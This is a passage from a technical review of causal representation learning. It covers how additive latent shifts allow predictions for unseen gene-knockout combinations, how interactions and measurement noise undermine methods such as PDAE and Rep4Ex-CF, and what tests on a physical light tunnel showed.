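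An invertible g multiplies all these densities by the same factor, so the formula also holds for the measurements. If some pattern of counts is twice as common after knockout 1 as in the control and three times as common after knockout 2, it is six times as common after both, up to a constant that is the same for all patterns. In theory, then, one can predict the distribution after both knockouts without an encoder, even with too few knockouts to identify Z. Identifying Z is also not sufficient for prediction, as the missing third knockout showed.

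In practice, estimating densities for thousands of genes is hard, and the formula can only reweight existing cells. In the simulation above, the centre of the pair (1, 1, 0) is 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the control, so almost no control cell could represent it. PDAE instead moves cells to the pair's region.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) assumes the same kind of distribution for the observations, which it calls an additive energy distribution, with one term in the log-density for each attribute. It contrasts this with earlier guarantees for decoders that sum one component per feature. Those decoders map each combination of attributes to a single observation and allow only limited interactions between attributes.

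Additivity can also follow from causal structure. Suppose each hidden feature in a network has its own mechanism, and two interventions change different mechanisms and no others. Yi and colleagues show that the log-density ratios then add exactly, even if the mechanisms are nonlinear. The argument does not apply if both interventions change the same mechanism. The whole theory also assumes that every condition can produce the same states, with different probabilities, so it excludes an intervention that fixes a hidden feature at exactly zero in every cell, as a complete knockout might.

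### What an interaction does to the prediction

Two knockouts interact if their joint shift differs from m₁ + m₂. This might happen because both genes act in the same pathway, so that switching off the second adds less than it would alone. Suppose each knockout shifts a single hidden feature by 1, and every pair has an interaction of −0.5. The additive model, trained on the control and single knockouts, fits those conditions perfectly and makes these predictions:

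| Genes switched off | Predicted shift | True shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The error grows with the number of gene pairs, so it rises faster than the number of genes. A nonlinear mixing function can magnify it. If the count is 100e^Z, for example, the predicted median is 739 for two genes and 2,009 for three, while the true median is 448 in both cases.

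The laboratory cannot detect the problem from single-knockout data alone. If it measures a pair, it can detect the interaction by estimating a separate shift for the pair and comparing it with the sum of the single shifts. This works because, under the identifiability theorem, the shifts of observed conditions can be recovered whether or not they add. The comparison still cannot establish anything with certainty about an unmeasured pair.

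Yi and colleagues prove that training data can determine the distribution of X for every combination of genes, however large, if interactions involve only a known list of gene sets. Their model gives each set on the list its own term in the log-density of Z, and the log-density for a combination includes the terms for all the listed sets it contains. The proof assumes that the training data cover every set on the list and that the list includes all subsets of each set on it.

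For example, if only pairs interact, the shift for three genes is

m₁₂₃ = m₁₂ + m₁₃ + m₂₃ − m₁ − m₂ − m₃.

With the numbers in the table, this gives 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, the true value. The guarantee covers general changes in the distribution, of which shifts are the simplest case. If each triple of genes also has a three-way interaction of 0.4, the prediction is off by 0.4 for three genes and by 1.6 for four, because four genes contain four triples.

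Allowing for pairwise interactions among 100 genes requires 5,051 conditions (the control, 100 single knockouts and 4,950 pairs) instead of 101, though fewer are needed if some pairs are known not to interact. It also amplifies estimation errors. For a combination of ten genes, the formula adds 45 pair shifts and subtracts eight times the sum of the single shifts. If each estimated shift has an independent error of the same size, the standard error of the result is about 26 times that of one shift, compared with about 3 times in the additive model. With limited data, the additive model could therefore be more accurate even when weak interactions exist.

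Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open how to model interactions in a principled way and still extrapolate. The theorem by Yi and colleagues answers part of that question, but it requires knowing which genes can interact and testing all of those combinations in the laboratory.

### Other conditions for unseen combinations and tasks

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies a related limit in models that add up contributions from parts of the input and from conjunctions of parts seen in training. In one task, a context cue indicates which of two features determines the answer. If each feature has appeared with that context in training, the model can answer correctly for a new combination of the two features by adding a function of context and feature 1 to a function of context and feature 2. If several cues stand for the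 same context, and training leaves out some pairings of cue and feature, the model can't form such a sum. The additive computation doesn't treat the cues as interchangeable, though a person might infer that they are.

In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider generating an image of a peacock eating ice cream when the training images include peacocks and other animals eating ice cream, but no peacock eating ice cream. They treat the descriptions "peacock" and "eating ice cream" as consequences of features in the image. The training data determine the distribution of images that satisfy both descriptions if the descriptions depend on separate features, but generally not if they share a feature, such as a beak. One can still construct some valid images if the shared feature has a value that occurs with each description. Zhang and colleagues also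 derive an approximate distribution by assuming that the kinds of image missing from the training data are rare in the world. That assumption is hardly relevant to gene knockouts, where combinations are usually missing because nobody has made them.

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) addresses new tasks rather than new combinations of interventions. It expresses an unseen task as a known task, the anchor, plus a transformation that also links pairs of training tasks. In its example, a model has seen cannon shots at speeds between 30 and 60 and must predict one at 65. The model takes the trajectory at 60 as the anchor and applies a change of +5, which it has seen between other speeds. PDAE also starts from cells in a known condition and applies a difference in labels, but it assumes that the same difference always causes the same shift in Z. Ousherovitch and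 Wang's network learns the effect of the change from pairs of tasks, and that effect may depend on the anchor. Without air resistance, a shot's range is proportional to the square of its speed, so going from 55 to 60 adds 575 units of range, and going from 60 to 65 adds 625. The network must learn how the effect of +5 grows with speed and continue that pattern at an anchor where it has never seen +5 applied. Ousherovitch and Wang say the approach works only where tasks have this kind of relational structure.

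## Observation noise and the assumption of noiseless mixing

The guarantees for Rep4Ex-CF and PDAE assume that X is an exact, invertible function of Z. Real instruments add random variation of their own. A camera's pixels fluctuate between two shots of the same scene, for example, and sequencing captures only some of a cell's transcripts. The simplest model of this is

X = g(Z) + e,

where the noise e averages zero and is independent of A, V and U.

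### What exact measurements provide

Without noise, an encoder that inverts g up to an affine map gives each cell's exact state and therefore its exact V. Rep4Ex-CF needs this exact V both to correct for confounding and to predict.

The proof of the PDAE theorem also relies on noiseless mixing when it treats the density ratio of a measurement under two conditions as a property of one hidden state. With noise, many states can produce the same measurement, and the ratio depends on all of them. PDAE's general model includes noise as a second input to g, but the theorems leave it out.

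Most of the field also assumes noiseless mixing. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 existing identification results from a single framework, in which every observation is a smooth, invertible function of the hidden features.

To isolate the effect of noise, let g be the identity, so that there is nothing to learn about the mixing. Let Z = a + V with V standard normal, and let e be normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. Subtracting the dose from the measurement leaves w = V + e instead of V. Given w, V is normally distributed with mean kw and variance ks², where k = 1/(1 + s²). At s = 1, a cell with w = 2 has an expected V of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

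### The deconvolution argument

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* remarks that additive noise can be reduced to the noiseless case. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, say the same of their own model, which recovers hidden concepts by comparing classes of images. Both give the point one sentence and refer to a 2020 paper by Khemakhem and colleagues. The argument has four steps:

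1. Take all the cells under one condition. Since e is independent of g(Z), the characteristic function of X is the product of the characteristic functions of g(Z) and e.
2. Divide by the characteristic function of e. This requires knowing the distribution of the noise, and its characteristic function must not be zero. For normal noise it is exp(−s²t²/2) at frequency t, which is never zero.
3. The quotient determines the distribution of g(Z), which is what a perfect instrument would have measured.
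4. Repeat this for every condition, then apply the noiseless theorem to the results. This gives g and the distribution of Z, up to the usual affine map.

The noise distribution must be known. In the identity example, X has variance 1 + s² at every dose. If the laboratory observes a variance of 5, V could have variance 1 and the noise variance 4, or V could have variance 4 and the noise variance 1. Measuring more cells would not distinguish these cases. Repeated measurements of the same cell would, but sequencing destroys it.

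Yi and colleagues extend the idea beyond additive noise to any random process that turns g(Z) into X, provided that the process is the same in every candidate model and never turns two different distributions of g(Z) into the same distribution of X. Poisson counts with mean g(Z) meet the second condition, because different distributions of the mean always give different distributions of counts. An instrument that records only whether a gene is on or off does not meet it, because many distributions of activity give the same share of "on" readings.

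In practice, deconvolution needs a lot of data. At frequency 1, normal noise multiplies the characteristic function by 0.61 when s = 1, by 0.14 when s = 2 and by 0.0003 when s = 4. With 10,000 cells, the sampling error is about 0.007, which hides the signal at s = 4. The laboratory would need over four million cells to make the sampling error as small as the largest possible signal at that frequency.

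Even with unlimited data, deconvolution recovers distributions but not individual values. It can show that V is standard normal across the dish, but a cell with w = 2 could still have a V of 0.5 or 1.5.

This is enough in principle for PDAE's task, which is to predict a distribution, because one could predict the noise-free distribution of g(Z) under a new combination and then add the noise back. PDAE instead encodes each noisy cell and shifts the encoding. In the simulation from the previous section, Z₁ is the logarithm of a point's distance from the origin. A control cell at distance 1, measured with an error of 0.1, has an error of about 0.1 in its encoded Z₁. Adding 1 to Z₁ multiplies the distance by 2.7 and increases the error to 0.27, whereas real cells at that distance still have a measurement error of 0.1.

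Rep4Ex-CF has a more serious problem, because its outcome regression needs Z and V for each cell.

### Linear invariance with noisy measurements

The encoder stage of Rep4Ex-CF tolerates noise better than the outcome regression does. Let h(z) be the encoder's output for cells in state z, averaged over the noise. The noise is independent of the dose and of V, so the average output at dose a is still E[h(Ma + V)]. The first four steps of the identifiability proof therefore apply to h and show that it is affine. Saengkyongam and colleagues do not state this extension, but it follows from their argument. A linearly invariant encoder thus returns an affine function of Z plus an error that averages zero in every state, so regressing the output on the dose still gives the right shift.

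However, the encoder that achieves this is not the inverse of g. Suppose there is one measurement, x, and the inverse of g is x + 0.5 sin x. Noise with s = 1 multiplies the average of the sine term by 0.61, so the average output of the exact inverse is no longer linear in the dose. The encoder x + 0.82 sin x compensates for this and passes the test. At s = 2 the coefficient would have to be 3.7, and the function would rise and fall, violating the invertibility condition. No encoder could then meet both conditions, so training would have to compromise between them.

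### What noise does to the outcome regression

Return to the identity example, where the encoder's output is simply X, and let f(z) = sin z. The outcome depends on V but not on e, while the laboratory observes only their sum, w. Among cells with dose a and residual w, V varies around kw with variance ks². Averaging a sine wave over that variation gives

E[sin(a + V) | V + e = w] = exp(−ks²/2) sin(a + kw).

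The damping factor exp(−ks²/2) is 0.78 at s = 1, 0.67 at s = 2 and 0.62 at s = 4. The damping alone causes no error in the average outcome, because averaging the right-hand side over all values of w gives exp(−1/2) sin a, which is the correct average at dose a for any noise level.

The harm comes from the term kw. Extrapolation works because a cell with a large V at a tested dose stands in for a typical cell at a higher dose. With noise, w carries less information about V, so the cells stand in for a narrower range of doses. The standard deviation of kw is 1 without noise, and 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24 at the three noise levels. As s grows, kw shrinks toward zero, leaving only exp(−1/2) sin a. This is the regression of Y on A, which cannot determine the outcome at an unseen dose.

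Rep4Ex-CF does worse than this because it fits a sum ν(x) + ψ(w). Because x = a + w, we can write a + kw as x − (1 − k)w, and the sine of that difference is not a function of x plus a function of w. When the noise is very large, the fit has to represent a function of a alone, which such a sum can do only if ν is a straight line. Rep4Ex-CF therefore reduces to a linear regression of Y on A.

The next table shows how quickly this happens for the outcome function in the published simulations, f(z) = −2z + 10 sin z. The doses are normal with variance 0.48, the same variance as doses spread evenly between −1.2 and 1.2. The last column gives the prediction at dose 3 from the best additive fit with unlimited data. The true average at that dose is −5.1.

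| Noise s | k | Damping factor | Prediction at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −5.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −3.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.88 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 8.2 |

The average outcome rises over most of the tested doses, then falls at higher doses. As the noise increases, the prediction moves towards 8.3, the value that a straight line fitted to the training data would give at dose 3.

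A linear outcome escapes this damage. If f(z) = βz, the average outcome given a and w is

β(a + kw) = βx − β(1 − k)w,

which is a sum of the required form. The fit assigns βx to ν and the rest to ψ, and the prediction at dose a* is exactly βa*. Economists know this as the ability of an instrument to remove the bias from measurement error in a linear regression. Curvature removes the protection. If f(z) = z², the fitted ν has only 55% of the true curvature at s = 1, 24% at s = 2 and 7% at s = 4.

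Additive noise does not bring back confounding bias. The dose is independent of V, U and e, so the average of U given a and w depends only on w, and ψ absorbs it. All the error in the table comes from f.

If the laboratory knew k, it could repair the regression in this example by replacing x with a + kw, the best estimate of the state. The average outcome would then be exactly a function of a + kw plus a function of w, even with confounding, and the prediction at a new dose would be correct given unlimited data. The repair relies on V and e both being normal, and it doesn't restore the lost range. Without noise, about 68 of 10,000 training cells have an estimated state above 3. That number falls to 12 at s = 1, to one or two at s = 2, and most likely to zero at s = 4. At dose 3, by contrast, half of the estimated states are above 3.

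### The noise test of Rep4Ex-CF

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the original method without such a repair. In their earlier simulation with one action variable, they added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4 to each of the two components of X. They report that the method still extrapolates when the noise is not too large, and conclude that it may be possible to relax the noiseless assumption.

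This can be consistent with the table, where noise of 1 is enough to give the prediction the wrong sign, because the two noise scales differ. In the table, s is measured in units of Z, while the experiment's noise is measured in units of X, which a random network produces from Z. The paper doesn't give a signal-to-noise ratio, but a rough calculation from its recipe for the network, ignoring any constant terms, suggests that each component of X changes by about 2.5 per unit of Z. Noise of 1, 2 and 4 in two such components would blur Z by about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, while V has a typical standard deviation of about 0.9. The lowest level would then be close to the second row of the table, where the prediction is still fairly good. These figures vary greatly between random networks.

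The evidence is a plot of estimated curves, with no numerical errors to show how fast accuracy falls as noise increases. The experiment also covers only additive normal noise and a single action variable. It is reasonable evidence that a little noise does not ruin the method, but it does not establish the noise level at which the method fails.

If 100 measurements respond equally to Z and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4, averaging them reduces that standard deviation to 0.4. Images and gene counts supply thousands of measurements, so a good encoder could remove much of the independent noise, but not noise that all the measurements share, such as a change in lighting across a whole image.

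### The noise test of PDAE

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested PDAE over a wider range of noise levels. They kept the two-dimensional simulation from the previous section and added eight measurements of pure normal noise, making X ten-dimensional. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 10. At each noise level, they tried eight random configurations of PDAE and of CPA and kept the best of each.

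PDAE performed best when the noise was low. As the noise increased, its lead over linear regression disappeared, and at the highest levels all the methods approached the error of pooling the training cells. The paper is inconsistent about where the lead ends, since it describes PDAE as matching linear regression at intermediate noise in one place, but as still ahead at moderate noise and matching it only at higher noise in another. The results appear only in plots and come from a single random seed. The test interventions had shifts inside the region covered by training, so the results do not show how noise affects the harder cases outside it.

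This experiment measures how hard it is to find the signal among irrelevant measurements. The two informative measurements remain exact at every noise level, so an encoder that ignored the other eight could always recover Z perfectly. The experiment therefore does not test the problem described above, in which the signal itself is noisy.

The training loss explains much of the difficulty. It uses distances between whole measurement vectors, and eight noisy coordinates alone put two cells about 4s apart. If a simulated cell is also wrong by 2 units in the signal, the distance rises from 0.4 to 2.04 when s = 0.1, from 4 to 4.47 when s = 1, and from 40 to 40.05 when s = 10. At high noise, the loss therefore hardly changes when PDAE gets the signal wrong. The measure of distributional fit has the same weakness, so all the methods score about the same at the highest noise levels.

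Linear regression uses the average of each measurement, and averaging removes most of the noise. With 16,384 cells per condition, as in the noise-free simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves a standard error of 0.008 in each average. The noise also leaves the two signal coordinates unchanged, so linear regression predicts them as well as it did without noise. PDAE therefore loses its lead mainly because its predictions get worse. This is relevant to gene data, where the noise is high and linear methods are hard to beat.

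### Treating noise as extra hidden features

The remark about deconvolution in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* also suggests handling noise by counting the noise variables as additional hidden features. X is then an exact function of all the hidden features again. The paper warns that this makes the diversity condition harder to satisfy. For genuine noise, it is impossible to satisfy.

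The condition requires the observed shifts to span the whole space of hidden features. In the ten-dimensional simulation there would be ten features, two real and eight noise. No intervention moves the noise, so every shift has zeros in those eight positions, and the shifts can span at most two dimensions however many interventions the laboratory tries. Rep4Ex-CF also fails, because M would have eight rows of zeros and could not have full row rank.

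Noise added to the measurements is another obstacle. If two real features produce ten measurements, each with its own error, the errors bring the number of hidden features to twelve. A smooth map from twelve dimensions to ten can't be invertible.

The failure of the diversity condition matters less for PDAE's task than it might seem, because the density-ratio criterion of Yi and colleagues does not require identifying every hidden feature. Noise that has the same distribution under every condition cancels from the ratio, so attaching it to X does not change the span rule for unseen combinations. The distribution of X under a new combination is still determined in theory, although the noise features are not. This reasoning does not extend to Rep4Ex-CF. The earlier example with one drug and two features showed that a distorted encoder can pass the linear invariance test when the drug does not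 move one of the features.

Zheng and colleagues show that some hidden features can be recovered even when others never change between conditions. In their model, X is an exact function of features that depend on the class of an image, such as whether the animal has a shell, and features that do not, such as the lighting. This mixing function need only be smooth and invertible. If the classes differ enough in which features they affect, the class-dependent features can be recovered up to their order and a separate invertible distortion of each one. These distortions need not be affine, so the result is too weak for extrapolation from a linear shift.

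### Noise that depends on the state

Additive noise has the same spread in every cell, which is often unrealistic. Suppose instead that the error is proportional to the signal, so that X = Z(1 + e), where e has standard deviation 0.5. The average of X at dose a is still a, so linear invariance still holds. But the residual X − a is now noisier at higher doses, and the best linear estimate of V from the residual falls from 0.80w at dose 0 to 0.62w at dose 1.2. The average of U given w therefore also depends on the dose, and ψ(w) can no longer account for it. Confounding re-enters the regression, so a linear outcome no longer guarantees safe extrapolation.

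*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which X can be any smooth function of Z and the noise, and the noise can depend on Z. In the paper's example, Z is the state of a patient's lung cancer, X is a chest X-ray, and the noise is how deeply the patient has breathed in. The disease may affect how deeply the patient breathes, and this changes many parts of the image at once.

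Earlier theory handles noise that depends on Z by splitting the measurements into three blocks and assuming that the blocks are independent given Z. Suppose Z has only two states, healthy and ill, and the second block looks dark in 20% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. Nobody observes the states, but the joint frequencies of the three blocks determine a matrix whose eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.7. Its eigenvectors give the first block's distribution in each state.

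In the X-ray example, the blocks are not independent given the disease, because they all depend on the same breath. Li and colleagues call this a misspecified structure and treat it as a disturbance of the matrix. If the disturbance has size at most P, each eigenvalue moves by at most κP, where κ is at least 1 and measures how sensitive the calculation is. With κ = 2 and P = 0.1, the first eigenvalue stays between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0.5 and 0.9, so the two states remain distinguishable. With P = 0.15 the ranges overlap and the guarantee lapses. In general, κP must be less than half the smallest gap between eigenvalues. (The paper once gives the threshold as the reciprocal of the correct quantity, but the proof uses the correct one.)

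This condition seems very hard to meet when Z is continuous. If the probability of a dark block rises smoothly with disease severity, a continuous range of values replaces the eigenvalues, and the smallest gap is zero.

For cases where the condition fails, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the recovered features:

error ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂) / c.

P and κ belong to the true model, and P̂ and κ̂ to the estimated one. The constant c measures how strongly the distribution of the second block changes with Z. The error is therefore small when the blocks are nearly independent given Z and the second block depends strongly on Z. The bound would be difficult to calculate for a real dataset because P depends on how the measurements relate to unobserved features.

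Neither result is enough for extrapolation, because both describe recovery only up to a smooth invertible map. Also assuming independent features and sparse effects strengthens the exact result to recovery up to a separate distortion of each feature, which is still too weak. Li and colleagues do not study interventions, so their theory has no counterpart to linear invariance that could remove the distortion.

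Li and colleagues use a variational autoencoder with one encoder for Z, another for the noise, and a learned distribution of the noise given Z. On simulated data it recovered Z better than five other methods, including one that assumes independent blocks and one that assumes noise independent of Z. Its accuracy fell when they removed the link between the noise and Z. These comparisons support modelling the dependence, but they don't test how well the method predicts the effect of an unseen intervention.

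## Tests on a real optical system

The noise tests in the previous section used normally distributed noise added to simulated data. In a physical apparatus, the noise comes from the hardware and may depend on the hidden features. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two devices built for tests of this kind, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel. In both, a computer controls the inputs and records the measurements.

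### The light tunnel

The light tunnel is a long chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, stand between them on motorized frames. The experimenter sets five numbers: the brightness of each colour (from 0 to 255) and the angle of each polarizer. Sensors record infrared and visible light before, between and after the polarizers, as well as the LEDs' current and the polarizers' angles.

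Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used the tunnel to test whether three methods can recover hidden causes. The five settings serve as Z, and the images and sensor readings are X. The experimenters know Z exactly, so they can score what each method recovers.

The mixing function is simple. Pixel brightness is roughly linear in the LED settings until the centre of the image overexposes. The polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β₀ accounts for light that leaks through even when they are perpendicular. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so rotating both polarizers together would not change the brightness. But the polarizers' frames also reflect light into a halo around the edge of the image, which reveals each angle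 separately. Different settings therefore give different images, and the mapping is injective.

A small network trained on 5,000 images labeled with their true settings predicted the settings of 500 other images with an R² of 0.976. The images therefore contain the information needed to recover the settings, so the camera doesn't explain why a method fails to find it.

However, the mapping is not exact. The LEDs flicker because they switch on and off 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add noise. Behind the polarizers, the relative strength of these two noise sources depends on the polarizers' angles. The noise therefore changes with Z and is not additive, which violates both the assumption of noiseless mixing and its usual relaxation to additive noise.

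For comparison, Gamella, Bing and Runge built a deterministic simulator. It calculates the sensor readings from physical formulas and produces images with a neural network trained on 108,900 real ones. They ran each method on real and simulated data from the same settings.

### Contrastive learning

The contrastive method, which Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, compares images from several environments to find hidden features and the causal links between them. In the reference environment, the five settings followed a linear causal network with normally distributed noise. Each of the five other environments shifted the mean of one setting. The method received 10,000 images from each environment, or 60,000 in total. Apart from the noise in the images, these data nearly satisfy the conditions of the PDAE theorem.

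The table gives averages over five random starts for this method and for CITRIS, a method for time series described below. The correlation score is the highest average correlation obtainable by pairing each learned feature with one true setting. Graph errors are the number of wrong arrows in the estimated causal network, with a reversed arrow counted twice.

| Method and score | Ideal | Simulated data | Real data |
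|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, correlation with true settings | 1 | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive, graph errors | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS, R² for matching settings | 1 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for non-matching settings | 0 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images, with nearly identical scores from every starting point. On real images, it returned very different causal networks from different starting points. Tuning did not help, and the recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings.

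Gamella, Bing and Runge conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process. They suggest this is because it has to detect interventions in the hidden space, which is harder when the same state can produce many different images. This is the most likely explanation, but besides removing noise, the simulator smooths out fine detail in the halo, the part of the image that reveals the separate angles. The comparison therefore points to the real mixing process, but doesn't fully separate the effect of its noise from the effect of its detail.

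Adding noise to the simulated images would help separate the two, provided the noise was realistic. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann found a case where artificial noise was misleading. They used a program that searches for formulas to fit measurements of light passing through the polarizers. It found the correct law in every run on simulated data with Gaussian noise, but on real data its answer depended strongly on the random starting point.

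The correlation score is also stricter than extrapolation requires, because it penalizes harmless linear mixing. If an encoder rotates two uncorrelated features of equal variance by 45°, a linear map can recover them perfectly, but the score is only 0.71. For five such features, a rotation always scores at least 0.45. This limit does not strictly apply to the tunnel, because its settings were correlated and an encoder can stretch features as well as rotate them. Still, a score of 0.285 is low enough to suggest that the encoder lost or distorted information. Regressing the true settings on all the learned features together would measure affine recovery directly.

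### Multiview learning and CITRIS

The multiview method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, takes two or more kinds of measurement of the same scene and looks for the hidden features they share. Gamella, Bing and Runge paired the images with three other views:

- the LED current and the readings of the light sensors before and between the polarizers, which depend only on the colours
- the sensor for the first polarizer's angle
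- the sensor for the second polarizer's angle

The method consistently recovered the colours from the first pairing, although different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which its theory does not allow. It failed to recover the angles from the other two pairings, although each angle sensor's reading is almost a perfect copy of the angle. In the search over training settings, a typical configuration gave an R² of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only about 0.38 for each angle.

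The encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the image encoder failed. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 when trained with the true angles as labels, so its architecture was powerful enough. Gamella, Bing and Runge suspect that the halo is hard to detect without labels, whereas the colours already have their own image channels. They stress that they formed this hypothesis after seeing the results.

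CITRIS learns from sequences in which the experimenter intervenes on one hidden feature at a time and tells the method which one. At each of the training sequence's 80,000 steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value with probability 0.7, and otherwise let the process run undisturbed. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, although its theory allows for noise and it should therefore have handled real images better than the contrastive method. The features it assigned to a setting barely predicted that setting, while some features predicted other settings much better.

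Longer training and several changes to the model did not improve the result. The test omitted the original procedure's method for selecting models, which requires the true hidden features. Gamella, Bing and Runge considered access to those features unrealistic, and scores during training showed no sign that omitting the method had harmed the result.

Noise cannot be the main cause of the multiview and CITRIS failures, because both methods did about as badly on noise-free simulated data. The cause could be optimization, network architecture or too little data. Gamella, Bing and Runge reproduced the original simulated experiments and consulted the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, which makes a simple programming error less likely. Their results count against using these methods as published, but do not rule out that better training could make them work.

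Linear methods can succeed on easier data from the same tunnel. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann used FastICA, which assumes linear mixing, to recover the three colours from six light-sensor readings, where the mixing is approximately linear. When they applied it to images with changing colours and angles, the recovered signals bore little resemblance to the true settings.

### Corrections and scope

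Gamella, Bing and Runge revised their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-developer of the multiview method, and colleagues. The errata clarify that the tunnel's mapping is injective and correct a false statement about the R² score for the multiview method. The abstract in the conference proceedings said that the tunnel "satisfies the core assumptions" of the field and that all the methods "fail to recover" the hidden causes. The revised abstract says that the tunnel satisfies the "basic problem setup" and that the methods fail to "consistently recover" the causes. The weaker wording is more accurate, since many of the theories assume noiseless mixing and the multiview method did recover the colours. There appears to be no separate published reply.

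The study tested how well three methods recover hidden causes. It did not measure predictions at input values outside the training support, and it did not test Rep4Ex-CF or PDAE. Both of those methods rely on an encoder that recovers the hidden features, so the results give reason to doubt such encoders on real images, though linear invariance might succeed where the three tested methods failed.

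Only the mixing function in this test is real. The experimenters chose how the settings vary and affect one another, so the tunnel cannot show whether a drug or gene knockout shifts hidden features linearly.

The tunnel could support a direct test of Rep4Ex-CF. The experimenter could fix everything except the red LED and set its brightness to A + V, where A is uniformly distributed between 100 and 150 and V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The method would be given only the images and an outcome, and would predict the average outcome at A = 200. Half of the test images would have a brightness above 200, compared with about 8 in 10,000 training images. Increasing the variation in V would improve coverage, but the LED's maximum brightness of 255 leaves little room for this. This test would combine real noise with a known answer, a combination that neither the simulations nor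 the gene data offer.

### Prediction when conditions shift

Several experiments on the two tunnels do measure prediction under changed conditions, though without first recovering hidden features. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann set up three:

- Linear regressions trained on 100 observations predicted the first infrared sensor's reading from various sets of other variables. The tests used 1,000 observations from each new condition, with changes to the LED colours, the sensors' exposure times or a polarizer angle.
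- A small image network trained on 9,000 images predicted the LED colours. The tests used 500 images from each condition, including brighter colours, other polarizer angles and other camera settings.
- In the wind tunnel, a network trained on 4,000 pressure curves predicted the position of a hatch. The tests changed the load on the exhaust fan, the precision of the barometer or its location.

Performance fell under the shifts. In the wind tunnel, increasing the number of readings that the barometer averages was enough to make the network fail. This changes the measurement noise but not the physical state, so inputs can fall outside the training distribution even when Z does not change.

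The most stable linear regression used only the three LED colours, which directly cause the sensor reading. Regressions that also used other sensors were more accurate under training conditions but worse when an intervention affected those sensors.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this trade-off. An outcome has two causes and two effects, all of which help to predict it. A shift of size t moves both causes and one of the effects. A predictor that uses all four variables has a mean squared error of 1/3 + t²/9. One that leaves out the shifted effect has an error of 1/2 whatever the shift, and one that uses only the causes has an error of 1. Using all four variables is best for shifts below about 1.2, but at t = 3 its error is 1.33, the highest of the three.

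A few labelled observations from the new conditions can show which predictor to use. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two predictors' errors, and that no algorithm can reliably manage with far fewer. In their example, choosing between the first two predictors takes about 40 times as many observations at t = 1.3 as at t = 3, so larger shifts, though more dangerous, are easier to notice. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies a related approach, fine-tuning several starting models on a few labelled examples. In its light-tunnel test, the models predict the red LED's setting from the other settings and six light readings, under weak and strong interventions, with 20 trials.

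Unlabelled measurements are sometimes enough to predict categories in a new environment, even if the process that generates the categories has changed. Goddard and Xiang (2026) present a method for this in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. Suppose a sensor averages 10 when a lamp is dim and 20 when it is bright, in every environment. If the sensor averages 17 in a new environment, the lamp must be bright 70% of the time there. The method makes this calculation separately for different values of the other measurements. It consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with on simulated and light-tunnel data, but like CIRRL, it needs measurements from the new environment.

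The tunnel also lets researchers measure noise separately. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) estimates the effect of one variable on another when their common cause is observed only through a noisy measurement. It tests its method, SPICE-Net, at two noise levels, with 5,000 training observations and 20 repetitions at each. An additional experiment on the tunnel estimates the noise distribution, which deconvolution requires.

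In some 2026 experiments, an algorithm chooses the conditions. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the sanity-check dataset to predict the light behind the polarizers under interventions on the red LED, without access to the polarizers' angles. The available data come from undisturbed operation and from interventions on green or blue. The paper compares all seven combinations of these sources in the deterministic simulator, with 192 observations each, before testing on real measurements. The study is exploratory, so the example illustrates the design better than it measures typical accuracy. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), an opponent with access to the prediction rule chooses among 49 sets of interventions on two light sensors and receives 500 real observations from each set it tries. The experiment measures how far the opponent can move the average prediction, which is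 a harder test than a shift chosen in advance.

*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) uses both tunnels to test whether large forecasting models, pretrained on many time series, change their forecasts by the right amount when an input changes. In the wind tunnel, the input is the load on the intake fan and the outcome is the air pressure, with 722 stretches of data. In the light tunnel, the input is the red LED and the outcome is the reading of a colour sensor, with 80 stretches. The true effects are known because the inputs were changed at random. They are 16.4 units of outcome per unit of input in the wind tunnel and 1.87 in the light tunnel.

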